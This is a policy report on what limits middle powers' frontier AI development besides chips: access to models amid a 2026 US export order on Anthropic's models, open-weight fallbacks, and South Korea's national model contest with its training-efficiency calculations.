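# Bottlenecks other than compute in middle powers' frontier AI development

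## What frontier AI development requires, and what counts as a bottleneck

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those in Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. A single model can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Governments elsewhere want to take part, and many have started by buying the specialised chips that AI runs on. A country with enough chips may still lack the electricity to run them, people who have trained a large model before, or another government's permission to use the strongest systems.

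### Terms

In writing on AI, a middle power is a country with substantial economic and institutional weight that hosts no developer at the frontier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means, so counting middle powers requires choosing a cutoff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its cutoff from SB 53, a Californian law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below that threshold, so France and Canada still count as middle powers. The threshold will become outdated as the frontier moves,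 and may do so within a few years, but it works as a rough check on whether a country hosts a frontier developer.

Compute means the chips used to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips deliver. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, also includes in its definition the software and infrastructure the chips need.

A model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, which they can switch off. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published and can't be taken back.

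### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI development starts with data. Developers collect text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. This takes a lot of human labour, as well as judgement about what to keep. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, experiments on what to keep can be expensive and error-prone, and their results come slowly. A team often learns whether it chose well only after training a model on the data.

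Pretraining comes next and uses most of the chips. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and each mistake leads to a small correction of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the scale at tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. So pretraining needs compute, electricity, and engineers who can keep a cluster of that size working. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

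Developers then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training. They show it worked examples from a field such as radiology, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. People judge some of the answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but a lot of skilled labour, though artificially generated data now replaces some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, through 2025, more of the improvement in AI came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, and less from making models larger.

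Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced very capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But it requires an existing stronger model that the developer is able to use. Distillation therefore lets a country follow the frontier cheaply but gives it no direct way to advance it.

During post-training, developers test whether the model does what it should. Before release, they also test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. These safety tests require specialists in the relevant fields and secure computers. Outsiders who want to examine a closed model also need the developer's consent.

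To release the model, engineers add an interface, filters and tools such as web search. Every answer uses compute, so a popular model needs a large supply of chips and power long after training ends. Release can also require a government's permission.

Finally, revenue from users helps to fund the next model. The policy writer Anton Leicht calls this a revenue flywheel and counts it among the inputs to frontier development, along with capital, energy, chips and talent. The research group Epoch AI reports that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. Developers need funding from somewhere, but it may not have to come from users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, yet Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

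### Five ways to take part

Building a frontier model is the most demanding of several AI goals a country can have. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel names three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building models. These can be divided slightly further into five levels of participation.

1. **Build.** A domestic developer trains a frontier model. Short of that, many countries train smaller models from scratch. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counted 21 government-backed projects of this kind in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.
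2. **Share in a joint project.** Several countries pool what they have. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that mid-sized economies probably cannot reach the frontier alone but could do so with combined computing centres, researchers and specialised data.
3. **Host.** A country provides land, power and buildings for computing that others run. At Stargate UAE, a cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is the builder, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site, and Nvidia supplies the chips, as Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) describes.
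4. **Test.** A public institute examines other countries' models for dangerous abilities. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every such body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings.
5. **Adapt and use.** Firms and agencies pay for access to a foreign model, or download an open-weight one and train it further on local data. Most government-backed model projects do the latter, and of the 25 that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta.

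A country may do well at one of these and ignore the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation regards adaptation as the contest middle powers can still win. Whether they can depends partly on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the frontier premium. If the gap is small, a country can rely on open-weight models, but if it is large, adaptation works only for a country with access to the best systems.

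The missing input depends on the level, as Singapore shows. The city-state has one of the world's densest pools of AI talent, but it has little spare land and a climate that makes cooling costly, and its more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centres already use about 7 per cent of its electricity. If Singapore wanted to host a giant cluster, it would run out of power and space first. If it wanted to test foreign models before their release, it would need the developers' consent rather than more power. A Singaporean bank that wants to use the strongest American model may need only Washington's permission.

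### Scarce inputs, limiting inputs and permissions

A country's bottleneck is the input that would most increase its ability to take part in frontier AI development if it had somewhat more of that input and everything else stayed the same. If these effects are quantified, the definition gives a formula for ranking inputs. It only makes sense once the country has said which level of participation it is aiming for.

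A bottleneck is the input that currently limits progress, which may not be the scarcest one. People who have trained a frontier model are scarce everywhere, but hiring ten more achieves very little if a country already has a good team and lacks a grid connection for its chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models how national AI inputs interact, argues that strength in chips allows growth only until water or electricity sets the limit. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) likewise argues that regions with limited grid capacity face barriers to deploying AI, however good their software. By contrast, Spring Fu, who runs a training academy at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, told Khaleej Times that a country can buy compute, but the investment sits idle without people who can use it. An academy director could be expected to think so, but both views can be right, for different countries or for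 one country at different times, because something else becomes the limit once a country has enough power.

Spending figures don't establish what a country's bottleneck is either. Only 9 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index concern data, and the UN panel considers data the layer where investment is scarcest. Data is therefore neglected, but more of it may or may not help a particular country advance.

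A country can have more or fewer engineers and megawatts, but a user either has a licence or does not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Governments had until then applied such export controls mainly to goods such as chips. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, Brookings explains, so it suspended the models for everyone. Extra engineers in Paris or Seoul could not have restored access, which returned only when the government lifted the controls.

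Permission is either granted or refused, but the answer can differ between customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a second letter, two weeks after the first, that exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. A country that has permission gains nothing from more of it, so permission looks unimportant until the country loses it. The relevant questions are how likely that loss is and how much the country could still do afterwards.

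### Why compute stays fixed

The rest of this report assumes that the country already has its chips, partly because they are so unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. For almost any other country, a list of obstacles to building a frontier model would start with chips, and the discussion would tend to stop there. Governments are also already working on getting chips, while what they will still lack once they have them is less familiar. Infrastructure accounts for 59 per cent of the 184 projects in CNAS's index, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

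Separating compute from the other bottlenecks is somewhat artificial, because money buys chips and researchers tend to move to where the chips are. This report therefore discusses compute where another constraint can't be understood without it.

### Which constraints are specific to AI

Published lists of what AI needs overlap a good deal. The consultancy BCG (2026) compares countries on capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) covers nearly the same items for Europe, with models in place of intellectual property, though a lag in models, which it estimates at 6 to 12 months, is more a result than an input. This report considers seven candidate bottlenecks. It removes compute from BCG's list, reads intellectual property broadly as practical know-how, and adds two things that neither list includes as separate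 items, access to the strongest models and the infrastructure for testing and safely holding them. Each candidate is paired with a case: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, South Korea's national model contest, Canada's researchers, electricity in Britain and the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland's Apertus model, the UK AI Security Institute, and Mistral with the proposals for a joint frontier project.

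Some of these constraints are specific to AI, while others affect much of the economy. A constraint is general if relieving it for another industry would also relieve it for AI. For example, if a new power line to a steelworks could equally well supply a data centre, the power shortage is general, and a ministry for AI is probably the wrong body to fix it. The classifications below are provisional.

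| Candidate | Would relief for another industry help here too? | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the strongest models | No. A licence to import jet engines opens no AI model. | Yes |
| Practical know-how | Very little. People learn to manage large training runs mainly by doing them. | Yes |
| Skilled people | Partly. Easier visas help every employer, but few of the arrivals will have trained a large model. | Partly |
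| Electricity | Yes. Cheaper power and faster grid connections help any heavy user. | No, but its form is |
| Training data | Mostly not. Clearer copyright rules would help publishers too, but few other industries need trillions of words. | Mostly |
| Safety infrastructure | Partly. Defence and nuclear sites have vetted staff and secure buildings, but no tests for AI models. | Mostly |
| Money | Yes. Deeper capital markets help any firm that needs to raise a lot. | No, but its form is |

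Electricity belongs on the list even though it fails the test. Negele and colleagues note that power costs much more in Europe than in the United States, which hurts a chemical plant as much as a data centre. But AI is unusual in how much power it needs at a single site. Stargate UAE is planned to draw roughly one gigawatt, around 70 per cent of the combined capacity of Singapore's data centres. A country can have plenty of electricity on average but no site where it could connect a load that large within a couple of years.

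Frontier development also needs funding that grows every year. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it spent before the first customer pays, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a system at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much as one did a year earlier. At those rates, the successor to a $300 million model would cost between $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion two years later. A government can find $300 million once, but few public budgets have a line that doubles or triples every year, and a developer that stops spending will soon fall behind the frontier.

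## Access to frontier models: the American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers worldwide lost access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of the American export order of June 2026. Most regained access to the publicly available one in less than three weeks. But the US government still has the legal power it used, and the strongest models have become important tools for building the next ones.

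### From the first invitations to the return of Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the organisations used it to search their own code and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced places for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal listed Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India among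 the countries.

On the day of that announcement, 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on examining frontier models before release. Under the order, national security agencies use a classified process to decide which models qualify, and developers may volunteer to let the government test those models for up to 30 days (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

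The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. The licence requirement covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government feared that foreigners would use it to attack computer systems. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its older ones running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check which of their internal tools and products called Fable automatically and reroute them.

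The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested this and found that several weaker models could find them, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Allied governments had no part in this argument, although the order also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

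The exemptions for trusted partners came on 26 June and did not extend to Fable 5. Anthropic described the organisations approved that day as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. These first exemptions covered the organisations' foreign employees but not allied governments.

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day. It had shown them to the US government in advance and, at the government's request but without an export order, first released them only to a small group. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that officials approved each of the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including "global partners".

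Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. According to 9to5Mac, it had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic restored it for some American organisations and was still in talks about international partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 only in September but had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

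### How an export licence reached a model in an American data centre

American export law controls "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, as well as the items themselves. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This is how the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, even though Fable's weights never left the company's servers.

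The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner, whatever their purpose.

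For the licence requirement to cover use of Fable from abroad, using a model has to count as exporting it, and this part of the government's case is harder to defend. A user in Paris sends text to an American data centre and receives other text back. The Commerce Department had told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software did not count as exporting it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

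Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers two ways the government might fill this gap. The government could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreigner who asks a model enough questions can copy much of its ability, a process called distillation. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The government could instead treat individual answers, such as attack code, as controlled technology, but the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal basis plausible, though he too doubts that remote use is an export.

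An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and the government lifted it a week later. Even a strong legal case does little for foreign users before a court rules. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than the suspension did.

The Biden administration had tried a different kind of control in January 2025, with a rule on model weights. It required a licence to send many countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, and companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception. An official summary, White House (2025), presented the rule's security standards as a way to let developers store and run closed models safely around the world. The rule would not have affected a Seoul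 bank's access to an American model over the internet.

The 2025 rule might have considerably affected a middle power that trained its own frontier model. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also covered certain weights that developers produced abroad on chips made with American technology. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the underlying statute remained intact. The 2025 rule had at least set out in advance which models it covered and how it would treat allies. The 2026 letter was addressed to one company, came with no published criteria and initially exempted no one.

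Hosting the hardware would not have solved the problem either, because the order's restrictions depended on who was using the model. An Emirati citizen would have needed a licence to use Fable even if it ran in a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### Why developers need access as well as users

Losing access to the best model would make a bank somewhat less productive, but it may also cause an AI developer to fall further behind, because leading laboratories now use AI to build AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

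Neither number measures how much faster the research goes. Even when AI writes code instantly, researchers may still have to wait for a free cluster or for someone to decide what to try next. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

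Suppose two laboratories start level and one works twice as fast because of its models. After a year, the slower laboratory will be where the faster one was after six months, and the gap will keep growing. In practice, outsiders should lose less, since they can usually buy a public model that does much of the same work. But they can't buy a model that the developer keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers. For example, Anthropic's latest restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, so a foreign laboratory that wants to build a competing model would not qualify.

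Contracts also limit what paying customers can do. In 2025 the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbade customers to use a model's outputs to train competing models. A publicly funded laboratory in an allied country would probably have to comply, so it could not openly use distillation, or training on the outputs of the strongest closed models, as a shortcut. Other developers seem less constrained. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copied some of its models' abilities by systematically querying them.

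China is the best evidence against overstating the importance of access to American models. American controls target China more than any other country, yet its best published models are only months behind American ones. Distillation may explain some of this, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, mentions reports that China has obtained access to Mythos. But Chinese developers also have large, experienced teams and capable coding models of their own. A middle power without such teams would find it harder to make up for lost access, although it can download China's published models.

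### Open-weight models as a fallback

Nobody can take back published weights, so an open-weight model protects a country from the kind of order that Anthropic received. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that open weights let a country run and adapt a model but don't give it the ability to train one. For a country that mainly wants to use AI, the important question is how much worse open-weight models are than closed ones.

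The gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models is now small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that had to switch from the best closed model to Kimi would therefore lose about three months of progress. That would be annoying, but few companies reorganise around AI quickly enough for it to matter much.

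The gap is larger in cybersecurity, the subject of the June order. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment from July, in which testers asked Kimi K3 (an earlier version of the same model) to turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. None of its attacks achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models achieved it for about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

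The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. A vetted defender with Mythos might see most of the difference the testers found. How well a model protects a defender also depends on what attackers have. A hospital that checks its software with a six-month-old model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one can find.

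Both estimates of the lag probably understate how far a country would be from the true frontier. Raschka compares open-weight models with closed models that anyone can buy, which leaves out restricted versions such as Mythos and whatever the laboratories use internally. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* makes a similar distinction, citing reports that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did but considering them unlikely to match Mythos 5 in the near term.

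The fallback also depends on companies continuing to publish open-weight models. The strongest ones come from Chinese companies, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict the release of future models, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would become outdated. If Chinese companies stopped publishing today and closed models kept improving, a country that relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about fifteen months behind the frontier in a year.

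A country that relies on Chinese open-weight models could switch to American ones if it accepted about three more months of lag at present. That would reduce its dependence on Beijing but increase its dependence on Washington. The US government exempts open-weight models from its review process, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August they were considering including them. For a country that only wants to adapt and use AI, I think open weights protect well against a sudden cutoff but less well against a long one.

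### Whether foreign revenue protects access

The suspension was short, and any similar one would probably be short too. Rozenshtein expected both the company and the government to want a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. *The Anthropic episode*, by the Grenoble law professor Théodore Christakis, argues against reading the suspension as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. American and European customers lost Fable at the same moment and got it back on the same day.

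Foreign customers are also worth a lot to the suppliers. Anthropic has opened an office in Seoul and agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, across 56 countries. Competition also gives suppliers a reason to keep their models available. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but Willison thinks GPT-5.6 Sol made the plan untenable (*Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators warned the administration that unpredictable restrictions could drive foreign businesses and governments to Chinese models (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

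This reply is convincing for models on general sale but much less so for restricted ones. A developer that earns its money from a public model loses little by keeping a stronger one from foreigners, and its government may prefer that arrangement. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts roughly this outcome, with broad access below the frontier and selective access at the top. Developers could limit a country's access without a government order by inviting few of its institutions.

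A supplier's wish for revenue does not determine what its government does. Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping Fable running in June but switched it off within hours. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

### Access guarantees since June

Allied governments began asking for assurances while the suspension was still in force. At the G7 summit in France in June, leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the newest American models, according to sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the idea there. CEPA objects that Washington could remove a country from the trusted list as easily as it had added it, so allies would compete to stay on it. Omran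 Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, instead told Axios that partners should help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

The closest thing to an agreement came on 15 November, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure AI supply chains. The declaration's text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but this phrase is in the preamble and commits nobody to anything. The declaration proposes five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chain security, but none specifically on access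 to models. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) also describes an agreement to protect technology and infrastructure, and mentions no promise to keep models available.

A useful guarantee would need more than this, such as a minimum notice period before a cutoff or continued access for existing customers while officials investigate a problem. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees, among other measures, but they also describe a precedent that should make those countries cautious. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because it could not fully rely on American assurances. Copying that response would be harder with AI, because a frontier model, unlike a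 navigation satellite, does not stay useful for years after launch.

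## Practical know-how: South Korea's national model contest

A country that cannot rely on foreign suppliers can try to build its own models, and South Korea has probably gone further with this than any other middle power. Since August 2025, its science ministry has run a contest between Korean companies to train a national model. Several contestants have published technical reports that show their practical know-how in unusual detail. In AI development, such know-how is mostly the ability to set up a large training run, notice when it is going wrong and fix it before weeks of work are lost.

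### How the contest works

Fifteen groups of companies applied, and the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The goal was a model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading ones. The ministry evaluates the teams roughly every six months and eliminates some each time, until two remain.

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes how the state supports chips, data and researchers. For the first round, the state rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver, two of the five teams, for the other three to use. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit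 researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. This was the money aimed most directly at know-how, and it was a small part of the budget. The whole budget is about $350 million, which is tiny by the standards of American laboratories.

### What "trained from scratch" tests

The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for tests by users. LG AI Research came first, according to Digital Today, and NC AI was eliminated because of its low benchmark score. The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team, but it also removed Naver Cloud, whose scores were high enough to continue. Naver's model contained vision and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a sound into numbers that the main language model can process.

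Under the ministry's rule, a team may copy an openly published design, but it must initialise the weights and train them itself. Initialising means giving the weights new starting values, usually random, so that the model begins without having learned anything. The expert reviewers checked this by reading the teams' technical reports and training logs. The ministry wanted proof of technical ability and a model that Korea could operate and improve in any situation, without foreign interference or restrictive licences.

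The test is good at measuring technical ability, because a team that starts from someone else's weights skips most of pretraining, the stage where a mistake costs most. It is less good at measuring independence. Motif Technologies, a startup that joined the contest later, trained its own weights, but about 70 per cent of its pretraining text came from collections that Nvidia had published. SK Telecom used other companies' open models to help write some of its training data. Both teams therefore benefited from foreign developers' work, though neither started from a foreign model's weights.

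Naver argued that the encoders were separate from the language model and that it could replace them at any time with its own versions, which it already had. Kan and colleagues add that the ministry had been unclear about which open components it would allow, and decided only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver's argument is fairly strong on security, because Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded. It is weaker on ability, because using another company's encoder doesn't show that a team can train one. But using Nvidia's data doesn't show that a team can produce its own either, and the ministry allowed that.

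The ministry then looked for a replacement team, and Motif got the place. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026) reports that Naver and NC AI declined to reapply, as did Kakao and KT, two large technology companies that had lost in the preliminary stage.

### How the model with the best index score lost

The four remaining teams released new models in July 2026, and in August the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model, Motif 3, had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks that is widely used to compare models from different countries. The ministry itself ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world on that index and first among models outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

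The ministry at first kept the individual scores private, but published them after Motif objected and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures in Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*. "NIA" is a set of tests from a Korean government agency, covering areas such as mathematics, Korean and safety.

| Team | Raw index score | Index (25 points) | NIA (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
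|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif fell behind mainly in the user evaluations. Two panels, one of 49 heads of AI startups and one of 185 members of the public, tried the models through websites the teams had built. Neither test was blind, so the panels may have preferred well-known companies to a startup. But a model can do well on benchmarks and still be unpleasant to use, and Motif also came last on the NIA tests, where brand should have had little influence.

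Motif also complained about how the ministry converted index scores into points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry divided each raw score by four, so a model needed a score of 100 to earn all 25 points. No model comes close to that, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to four. This choice of scale was fairly arbitrary, and it affected the result. If the ministry had instead given the best entry all 25 points and scaled the others to match, Motif would have finished third with 78.9 points and LG last with 77.6.

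The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance and that the contest also rewards practical use. Practical use is a reasonable aim, but it is different from reaching the frontier. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Upstage's model averaged 85.4 on a set of Korean tests, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, at 84.9, and did particularly well on Korean office work. A ministry could sensibly prefer it to Motif 3 for use in Korean offices, but probably should not if it is trying to catch up with Anthropic.

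### How much work SK Telecom got from its chips

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, shows the difference between having chips and using them well. The company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough calculation. The model has 519 billion weights, most of them in small sub-networks called experts. Each piece of text passes through only a few experts, so about 33 billion weights are active at a time. SK Telecom trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Training took about 73 days, using 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for the first several days and 1,536 after that.

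For every token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly six operations per active weight per token:

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations that mark a frontier model in Californian law.

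If SK Telecom added the extra chips after a week, it used about 108,500 chip-days, and each chip averaged about 211 trillion useful operations per second. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly 990 trillion per second for 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips achieved about 21 per cent of that peak. SK Telecom did some of the work in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high, and the chips achieved about 11 per cent of that higher peak.

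The inputs are mostly accurate, although the three training stages the company describes total 9.26 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion, which would lower the first share from 21 to 20 per cent. The formula's omissions matter more. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the others around it, calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, post-training, trial runs and the generation of artificial training text. The 21 per cent figure therefore understates how busy the chips were, and the whole project needed more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

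Even good engineers never get close to 100 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. SK Telecom had expected 384 trillion operations per second from each chip, based on DeepSeek's published figures. Its cluster was slower, partly because of the network between the servers, so it added chips to stay on schedule. It used about 40 per cent more chip time than planned.

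This shortfall can't be attributed to skill alone, since a faster network would also have helped. A test that SK Telecom ran on a fixed set of chips isolates skill better. With the initial settings, which spread each group of experts across 32 chips, each chip performed 95 trillion operations per second. The engineers raised this to 261 trillion by spreading each group across eight chips instead and dividing the model's layers into more stages. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and combining some steps of another calculation brought it to 302 trillion.

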